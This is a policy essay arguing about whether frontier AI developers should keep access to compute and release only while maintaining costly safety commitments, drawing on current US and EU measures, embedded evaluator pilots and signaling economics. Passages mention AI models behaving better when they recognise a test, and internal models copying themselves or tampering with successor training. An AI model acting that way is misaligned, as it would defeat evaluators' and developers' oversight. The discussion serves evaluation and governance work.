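# Costly continuing commitments as a condition of access to frontier AI development

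## What an eligibility rule is, and who controls access to frontier AI today

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies do this, using very large computing clusters. Most governments that try to make this work safer ask the companies to publish safety plans or let outsiders test their models. A different approach would reserve the largest clusters, or permission to release a model, for companies that pay for certain safety work every year.

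Suppose a company submits a finished model to a government laboratory, the model passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, and the company releases it. A month later, the company dismisses the staff who built the safeguards. It keeps its permission to release the model because that permission depended on the test. Now suppose the law instead lets the company train and release models only while it maintains a safety team with its own budget and share of the company's computing power. If the company disbands the team, it loses access to its computing cluster, however well its last model did in testing.

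An eligibility rule, such as the requirement to hold a driving licence, determines who may do something. A speed limit is not an eligibility rule, because it governs how people drive. A driver passes the test once and may hold the licence for decades, but must keep paying for insurance, and in most countries may not use the road if that insurance lapses. The driving test is like a one-off audit, an examination of a developer or model at one date, after which permission holds until the next examination. Insurance is like a continuing commitment, a costly activity that a developer must keep up to stay eligible. If the developer stops, its access ends or is suspended.

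An annual audit is still a one-off audit by this definition, because the developer keeps its permission between audits whatever it does. A legal duty to employ safety staff is not a continuing commitment if the only penalty for neglecting it is a fine, since a rich company can pay the fine and carry on.

Either kind of rule needs a gate, a point at which someone can refuse access. Frontier AI has four:

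- **Compute.** A chip maker or cloud company can refuse to sell or rent the hardware.
- **Training.** An authority can forbid a developer to start a training run.
- **Internal use.** An authority can forbid a developer to put a trained model to work inside the company, for instance on writing its own code.
- **Release.** An authority can forbid a developer to offer the model to outsiders.

The point at which a rule applies limits which harms it can prevent. A check at release comes too late if thieves copy the model during training, or if the model does damage while only employees are using it.

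### Rules about models and rules about companies

A legislator also has to decide what a rule applies to. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies rather than individual models.

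Much of their case is that training compute is now a poor measure of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question, so part of its ability comes from computing power used after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the California threshold. The operations used in training are also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute that generated artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and companies would have reason to count in ways that kept them just under the threshold.

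Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, to decide whether to regulate it. They add that some risks, such as a leak of the company's algorithmic secrets or an insider sabotaging its safety-critical systems, are not tied to any particular model, so testing the finished product would not reveal them. US law already regulates banking and insurance at the company level, where risky products change quickly. There are also few frontier AI companies to supervise, between five and ten in the United States by their count.

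Spending is also a proxy. A developer that copies other companies' methods could reach dangerous capabilities cheaply and stay outside the rule. But spending is probably the more reliable measure for companies that advance the frontier, since they tend to spend heavily whichever technique is popular.

The distinction matters because a continuing commitment almost has to be a rule about companies. A company employs a safety team, and its record of past incidents builds up over many models. The Carnegie paper, however, leaves open what regulation should require, from light duties to strict ones, and its argument about whom to cover would apply equally to a law that only required disclosure.

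The first version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) combined both methods. It defined a frontier model by the same figure of 10^26 operations, then sorted developers by size. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer were $5 billion and $10 billion. Rep. Obernolte's office defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies the paperwork.

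### Control by the White House

No US statute makes a developer obtain permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The federal government has nonetheless held models back.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It followed the restricted release in April of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Under the order, officials were to design a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier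 models*.

Participation is voluntary. Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. TechTarget questioned how voluntary the scheme would be for companies that sell, or hope to sell, to federal agencies.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used a different power, issuing an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to the think tank CSIS's report *Toward a Federal Framework*. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limited only what officials could do under that section of the order. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal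 Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". That is a fair description of the effect, but a licensing scheme normally has published conditions, and a developer that meets them can expect its licence. In June the companies had no published conditions to meet.

The administration still preferred agreement to regulation. On 29 September the White House presented a further executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised that preference (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It had no deadlines until the White House published them in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).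 By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The promise of an internal team is the closest current practice comes to making a standing safety team a condition of access. However, the pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that dissolved its team would break its promise but keep its right to train and release models.

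### State laws and the European code

Three states have passed frontier AI laws. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. CSIS compared these laws with other state bills, company commitments and Europe's rules, and found four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (with redactions if needed), assessing the risks of the developer's models, and taking steps to reduce those risks. Incident reporting is also common.

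The California, New York and Illinois laws differ on third-party evaluation. California and New York leave it optional, after legislators in both states considered making it compulsory and dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement. None of the three laws makes permission to train or release a model depend on continuing a particular safety activity. ARI objects more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A company may have to describe its safety work publicly but can still decide how much of it to do.

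California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have gone further by placing duties on companies that provide compute and requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills. US export controls keep advanced chips from some foreign buyers based on their identity and location, regardless of how carefully they work.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties in the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers the same four duties. The European regime is broader than the American laws because its compute threshold is lower, officials can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and the listed risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act does not require third-party evaluation. Under Article 93 of the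 Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives the Commission some control over releases, but it would have to decide to use that power. A developer that neglected its safety work would not automatically lose access to the market.

### Bills in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its July text would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have had to retain a licensed verification organisation for "ongoing assessment", with a report at least every six months.

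The July FRONTIER Act would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lapsed after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. This procedure would have been the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground, so an improvised intervention like the one in June would have become harder to defend. The bill would have barred states from making certification or registration a condition of developing a model where the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, so a state could not have enacted a continuing commitment of that sort.

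*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills as of 4 December, none of which overrides stronger state laws. One is a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised bill, but the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the administration's current practice into law.

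In a separate Senate negotiation, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were reportedly drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, override state laws, and let the federal government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). No text had appeared by then. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

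### Which of these contain a continuing condition

| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | What it asks of a developer | Does access end if the developer stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Early government access, by choice | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety team, auditor, internal controls | No |
| California and New York laws | Passed | Disclosure, risk assessment and mitigation | No |
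| Illinois law | Passed | The same, plus outside evaluation | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation | Only if the Commission acts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Revised version now before Congress | Disclosure, audits, yearly registration | Yes, for registration alone |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal standards and testing | The power to block turns on the model's danger |
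| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval of each model before release | No; approval attaches to the model |
| Senate draft | Stalled, no text | Duty of care | The power to block turns on the model's danger |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over their development work. This duty would have no end date, and it would become a continuing commitment if a lapse in oversight automatically ended a company's access to frontier AI development.

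Only the July FRONTIER Act has the full legal form of an eligibility rule. Under the Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has paid a fee and has a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. That wording covers training, internal use and release. But a careless developer could meet these requirements as easily as a careful one, because the statement only gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, and the fee only covers the cost of running the register.

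The penalty for operating without a current statement would also be light, at $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the average yearly AI spending of the smallest company the clause covers. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which would be the more serious threat. A developer that neglected the audits and ongoing verification, where the safety work lies, could be fined up to $1 million a day but would keep its registration. The July text does not link the yearly statement to these duties, but an amendment could make the statement valid only while the developer's audit and verification were up to date.

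## What one-off audits miss, and the argument for continuing commitments

Congress could amend the July FRONTIER Act so that a developer lost its registration whenever its safety work lapsed. Legislators would then have to explain why yearly audits and fines were not enough. Proposals of this kind are rare, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It has five premises:

1. An audit shows a developer's condition on one day, and the developer can prepare for that day.
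2. A continuing cost is easier for a careful developer to bear than for a careless one.
3. The activity that the developer pays for lowers risk.
4. A regulator can see whether the developer is still paying.
5. Excluding some new developers does less harm than the rule prevents.

If all five hold, a developer's access to the largest computing clusters, or its permission to release the most capable models, should depend partly on whether it keeps up costly commitments.

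A yearly inspection might not be enough to enforce a rule that requires a standing safety team, because a developer could assemble the team for the inspector and give its members other work the following week. Developers would also differ in their willingness to accept the rule. One that already wants such a team gives up little by keeping it, while one that considers the team a waste may decide that frontier work is not worth the expense. Economists say a cost separates the two when only careful developers choose to pay it. The threat of losing access is also a stronger incentive to comply if a developer expects large future profits from that access.

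The argument can partly survive if either premise 2 or premise 3 is false. If careless developers also pay for a safety team, the rule does not keep them out, but the team may still make their models safer. If the team achieves nothing, the rule may still keep careless developers out, though everyone else wastes money. The argument fails if both premises are false. It needs premise 4 either way, because a developer could otherwise stop paying without anyone noticing.

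Premise 5 is a comparison, and audits can also keep developers out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on a legislative blueprint from OpenAI, describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. A continuing commitment would add to that burden every year.

Any company can change after an auditor leaves, so that part of premise 1 needs no evidence. The premise's other part, whether organisations behave differently because an auditor is present, does need evidence, and researchers have measured this in hospitals.

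### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, conducts unannounced inspections, called surveys, at each hospital every 18 to 36 months. Its inspectors stay for a week and collect data on matters such as infection control and the handling of medicines. According to AcademyHealth, a hospital that loses its accreditation can suffer in reputation or even close, and many hospitals now train their staff in "survey readiness".

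Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to hospital during an inspection week with patients admitted in the few weeks before and after. Hospitals do not choose the week, so the two groups should be similar. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the other weeks. That is about 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. Death rates returned to their usual level once the inspectors had gone.

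The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated the fall at 0.38 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to nothing or about twice the estimate. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the death rate fell because hospitals treated fewer people that week.

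The improvement also seemed unconnected to what inspectors look for, such as infections caught in hospital. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article for Harvard Medical School, the researchers suggested that this was because clinicians are more vigilant in general when someone is watching them closely.

These results support premise 1 and suggest that unannounced inspections only partly solve the problem. The hospitals could not prepare for a particular date, yet the inspectors still saw them in an unusually good week. But the overall death rate fell by only about 2.5 per cent of its normal level, so anyone who judged a hospital by its deaths in that week would have been nearly right. A company that knows the date of its audit may be able to distort the results more, although the hospital study does not measure how much.

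Being watched lowered the death rate in these hospitals without any new spending requirement. The study therefore supports keeping inspectors on site all year at least as strongly as it supports requiring hospitals to spend money.

It also does not show that periodic inspection is useless. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of accreditation and patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study concluded that accreditation did harm overall. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards with those that did not, but well-run hospitals may both comply more and have fewer patient deaths. A separate evaluation, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant gain in the safety or effectiveness of care, and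 a possible rise in in-hospital deaths.

### Models that recognise a test

Hospital staff can see when inspectors have arrived, and an AI model can sometimes infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested.

Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that a model's awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects how it behaves.

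A model could behave well whenever it suspects a test and badly at other times. Suspicion alone does not prove this, because a model that is just as suspicious during ordinary work might behave the same way in both settings. But the suspicion may have caused the good behaviour, so a pass by a suspicious model is weaker evidence of safety.

More frequent or unannounced tests would not solve this. An unannounced visit can catch a company off guard, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. A developer's own safety team would face the same difficulty with its tests, but it can also study how the model was trained and what it does in everyday use inside the company, where the tasks are real.

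In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after something goes wrong.

### Tests just before release

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A model the company uses internally might set up an unauthorised copy of itself, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, which testing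 the model alone would not reveal.

Apollo cites the breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI published a report on the breach in August. According to Apollo, the problem arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and has an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing follows from where in development the harm occurs.

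A pre-release test can also fail because the evaluator runs out of time. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate every frontier model before release. As Khan points out, the centre could not have blocked a release, and developers could have released their models if it missed its deadline. If five companies had finished models in the same month and the centre had the staff to test only three, the other two could have been released untested.

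Congress could reverse the default, so that developers could not release a model until the centre had finished testing it. An understaffed centre would then delay careful developers as well as careless ones. A continuing commitment has the modest advantage of spreading the regulator's work over the year instead of concentrating it in the weeks before a release. But someone still has to check that the safety team exists and has its computing power, and a regulator without enough staff to test models may not have enough to do that either.

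### Frequent and permanent audits

Defenders of audits can reply that all of these are faults of rare, late audits. An auditor can visit often, arrive unannounced, or stay permanently.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried auditing AI companies without waiting for a model release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. It designed the exercise to assess companies and to be repeated at intervals.

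In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this had begun for six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

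METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The first results came out on 5 November, from an assessment with broader redaction terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified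 tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's judgement for much of the case.

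The access nonetheless produced a disagreement. METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on AI systems taking over AI research, using a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less evidence.

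OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the safeguards around them and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.
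- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo considers this right to describe its working conditions essential to the agreement.

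The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are stricter in one important respect. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Apollo considers outside scrutiny most urgent for those models. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

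Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the promise to match Anthropic that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

Even the Anthropic arrangement has critics. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers some of the concern about independence, as does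 METR's refusal of payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says this refusal covers all of its work of this kind.

The objection about authority still stands. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow and go on training models with the same computing clusters. OpenAI's pilots expire on their own.

If a law suspended a developer's access to compute whenever it shut its evaluators out, hosting them would be a continuing commitment, because the developer would have to keep doing it to stay eligible. The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks audits must be occasional, but it concedes much of what is in dispute. Premise 1 is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release, but a poor reason to prefer a safety team on the company's payroll to outside evaluators permanently based there.

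### Results and inputs

Unlike most continuing commitments, audits can examine results. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a biological weapon and see what it produces. A rule about a safety team covers salaries, computing time and headcount, which are inputs, so a developer could employ a hundred safety researchers, ignore everything they recommended and still satisfy it every month. A record of past incidents is closer to a result, but a short record may only mean the company reports little.

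The contrast is less sharp in practice, because auditors often look at inputs too. The yearly audit in OpenAI's blueprint would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but Khan notes that it would not have tested whether the developer's public reports were complete. For some risks, auditors have no accepted result to examine. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's direction, or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

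Where no good test exists, paying people to look for problems and invent better tests may be the most that a regulator can require. But some risks, such as some kinds of help with weapons, do have good tests, and a regulator would be foolish to accept spending on safety staff instead. A developer's spending on safety is not evidence that a particular model is safe to release, so the requirements for release would still need to include a test of the model.

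## When a cost distinguishes careful developers from careless ones

Spending on safety could still be evidence about a developer, though not about a particular model. Under premise 2, a required safety team would burden a careless company more than a careful one, and might keep the careless company out of frontier work.

Economists call such a cost a signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a signal is informative, using the example of an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. A poor worker produces 1 unit of value and a good worker produces 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this example teaches them nothing useful. Good workers find education easier, so an amount y costs a poor worker y and a good worker y/2.

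The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. After paying for the education, a poor worker who meets the requirement keeps 2 − y\*, which is less than 1 if y\* is above 1, while a good worker keeps 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for example, a poor worker who studied would keep 0.5 instead of 1, and a good worker would keep 1.25, so only the good workers study.

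Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the good workers more without sorting workers any better. If education costs both groups the same, no requirement can separate them, and either everyone studies or nobody does. Economists call this pooling. Spence showed that employers may go on demanding a qualification that carries no information, because they assume any applicant without it is a bad worker.

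### When access is worth billions

Under an eligibility rule, developers accept a costly commitment in return for access, rather than for a higher wage as in models of job-market signaling. The commitment separates careful developers from careless ones only if its cost exceeds the value of access for careless developers but not for careful ones.

Investors' valuations give a rough idea of what access is worth. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised $7.5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #173*. For investors to earn a 10 per cent annual return at that valuation, the company would need to make about $5 billion of profit a year, and a developer shut out of frontier work would lose much of that.

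If a careful developer and a careless one each value access at $5 billion a year, both will pay for a legally required safety team that costs $200 million a year. Both would also pay for a team that costs $4.9 billion, and both would give up access if it cost $5.1 billion.

The careful developer has an advantage because it would have hired some safety staff anyway. If it would have spent $300 million a year without the law, the rule costs it $300 million less than it costs its rival, and a required team costing between $5 billion and $5.3 billion would drive out only the careless developer. But to find that range, the regulator would have to know the value of access to within about 6 per cent, and the required team would use up nearly everything the careful developer gained from access.

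Whether a cost separates the careful developer from the careless one depends on how much the cost differs between them. If the difference is small, raising the cost only moves them from both paying to both leaving. Spence's example can fail in a similar way if applicants can buy education only in blocks of one or three units, because one unit is too little to deter the less productive workers and three is too much for the more productive ones.

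A high price could even favor careless developers. A developer that skips safety checks can release sooner, so access may be worth more to it. If a careless developer values access at $5.5 billion and a careful one values it at less than $5.4 billion, requiring a team that costs $5.4 billion would drive out only the careful one.

A safety team's payroll, at any realistic size, will therefore not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Both kinds will pay it, so the case for requiring the team has to rest on premise 3, that its work makes models safer.

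Other costs rise more steeply with carelessness. If the safety team could hold back a model until the developer fixed the problems the team had found, a careful developer might wait two weeks and a careless one six months. If access were worth $5 billion a year, those delays would cost about $190 million and $2.5 billion respectively. But a careless developer would press its own staff to approve the model early.

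A bond is a sum that a developer deposits and loses if it causes a serious incident. If the yearly chance of an incident is 1 per cent for the careful developer and 30 per cent for the careless one, a $20 billion bond costs the careful developer an average of $200 million a year and the careless one $6 billion, not counting the expense of tying up the money. The careless developer values access at $5 billion, so it should leave.

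That calculation assumes the careless developer knows it is careless. People often skimp on precautions because they think the danger is small. A company that wrongly estimates its chance of an incident at 1 per cent will post the bond as readily as the careful developer, and will forfeit it only after the harm has occurred.

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) describes a similar difficulty with signals from AI companies. A company can send some signals without changing much of what it does, while others require so much that it may be unable to compete. Rosenstock also asks how easily a company could fake a signal. A safety team is fairly easy to fake, since a company can call people safety researchers even if they spend most of their time on products.

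Pooling does harm beyond the wasted money. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers who cannot show that they are careful will face distrust, and that their competitors will cut corners for fear of falling behind. A signal that worked would let a careful company slow down with less fear that its rivals were racing ahead. If every company has a safety team because the law requires one, knowing that a rival has one offers little reassurance.

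### Pledges, bonds and payrolls

These costs also fall at different times. In a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A pledge to keep a safety team |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way of recovering the money | A registration fee or a new testing facility |
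| Installment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | The salaries and computing time of a safety team |
| Reducible cost | At the start, with a chance to earn it back | A bond that the regulator returns after years without a serious incident |

The White House accord is an example of tying hands. Signing it cost the six companies almost nothing, so a careless company could have signed as easily as a careful one. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, but only if outsiders notice the breach and care about it.

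A safety team is mainly an installment cost, but it may also be partly reducible, because research that makes a model more reliable can make it easier to sell. That would make a safety requirement cheaper to accept but less informative, since a careless company would want the same research for its commercial value. Spence similarly argued that if education raises productivity enough, everyone invests in it and it may no longer distinguish one person from another.

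CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. Spence's workers pay for their education up front and have no promise to break. A continuing commitment combines the two, because a developer has to keep paying for a safety team and loses access if it stops. Losing access could cost far more than the team, so the rule can also give developers with no interest in safety a reason to comply.

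### What a developer stands to lose

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying police officers and other enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed for taking bribes. According to Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching notes, the extra pay must equal the bribe multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of detection. For a $1,000 bribe, the job must pay $3,000 more than the alternative if the chance of detection is one in four, and $19,000 more if it is one in twenty.

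Such pay would be a windfall for the officer, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging an entry fee for the job. The officer would then earn no more than a normal wage overall but would still lose the premium if dismissed. But Olken notes that, in practice, a government that collects large entry fees has an incentive to dismiss people without cause and sell their jobs again.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applied similar reasoning to companies whose customers cannot check a product before buying it. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, the company has no future profit to protect, so it sells shoddy goods at the price of good ones. A higher price deters cheating if the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers cared only about money and that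 every customer would learn of the cheating at once.

Unlike Spence's mechanism, which keeps the wrong people out, this one gives selfish people a reason to behave well. A careless developer could join, expecting to make a great deal of money, and look after its safety team to avoid losing that money.

Let R be a developer's forfeitable rent, the profit above a normal return that it earns each year and would lose if its access ended. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the developer places today on a dollar next year. Its rents from next year onwards are worth δR + δ²R + δ³R + … today, which adds up to δR/(1 − δ).

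Cutting a corner, such as moving the safety team to product work for a year, brings a gain of G. With probability p, the regulator discovers this and withdraws access permanently. A developer that cares only about money will obey the rule if

G ≤ p × δR/(1 − δ)

The same limit applies to a developer that plans to cut the same corner every year, because each year's gain has to outweigh that year's risk. Klein and Leffler's result is the case where p = 1.

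With R at $2 billion and δ at 0.8, the developer's future rents are worth $8 billion. If p is 0.25, the threat deters any corner-cutting that gains up to $2 billion. The other rows below change one or two of these illustrative figures:

| Situation | R | δ | p | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 | $2 billion |
| Weak detection | $2 billion | 0.8 | 0.05 | $0.4 billion |
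| Decisive race expected soon | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.5 billion |
| Weak detection and a race | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | $0.1 billion |
| One year's suspension, not permanent exclusion | $2 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 | $0.4 billion |

A one-year suspension deters only a fifth as much as permanent exclusion, because the developer keeps most of its future rents. But regulators are more likely to impose suspensions, since permanently closing a large company would harm its customers and staff.

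### Detection and punishment

The p in the formula is the chance that a developer loses access, which may be much lower than the chance of an inspection. Olken tested the effect of inspections on village road projects in Indonesia by raising the probability of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent in randomly chosen villages. Missing spending on the roads fell from about 28 per cent of the total, but it was still 19 per cent in the villages that knew the auditors were coming.

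Olken considers why the theft did not stop. The auditors' findings matched those of independent engineers to some extent, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which could not prove a crime. Audits also led to more hiring of officials' relatives, which the auditors did not check.

A regulator could have trouble enforcing a requirement to maintain a "serious" safety team. Even if it found that safety researchers had spent half their time on products, it might be unable to persuade a court to close the company over disputed timesheets. A rule that required a stated amount of computing time for safety work would be easier to enforce, although a developer could waste the computing time.

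Olken's notes also cover Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which tests whether well-paid officials have more to fear from being caught. After a crackdown on corruption began in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 per cent. Monitoring later eased, and prices rose to about 10 per cent below their original level.

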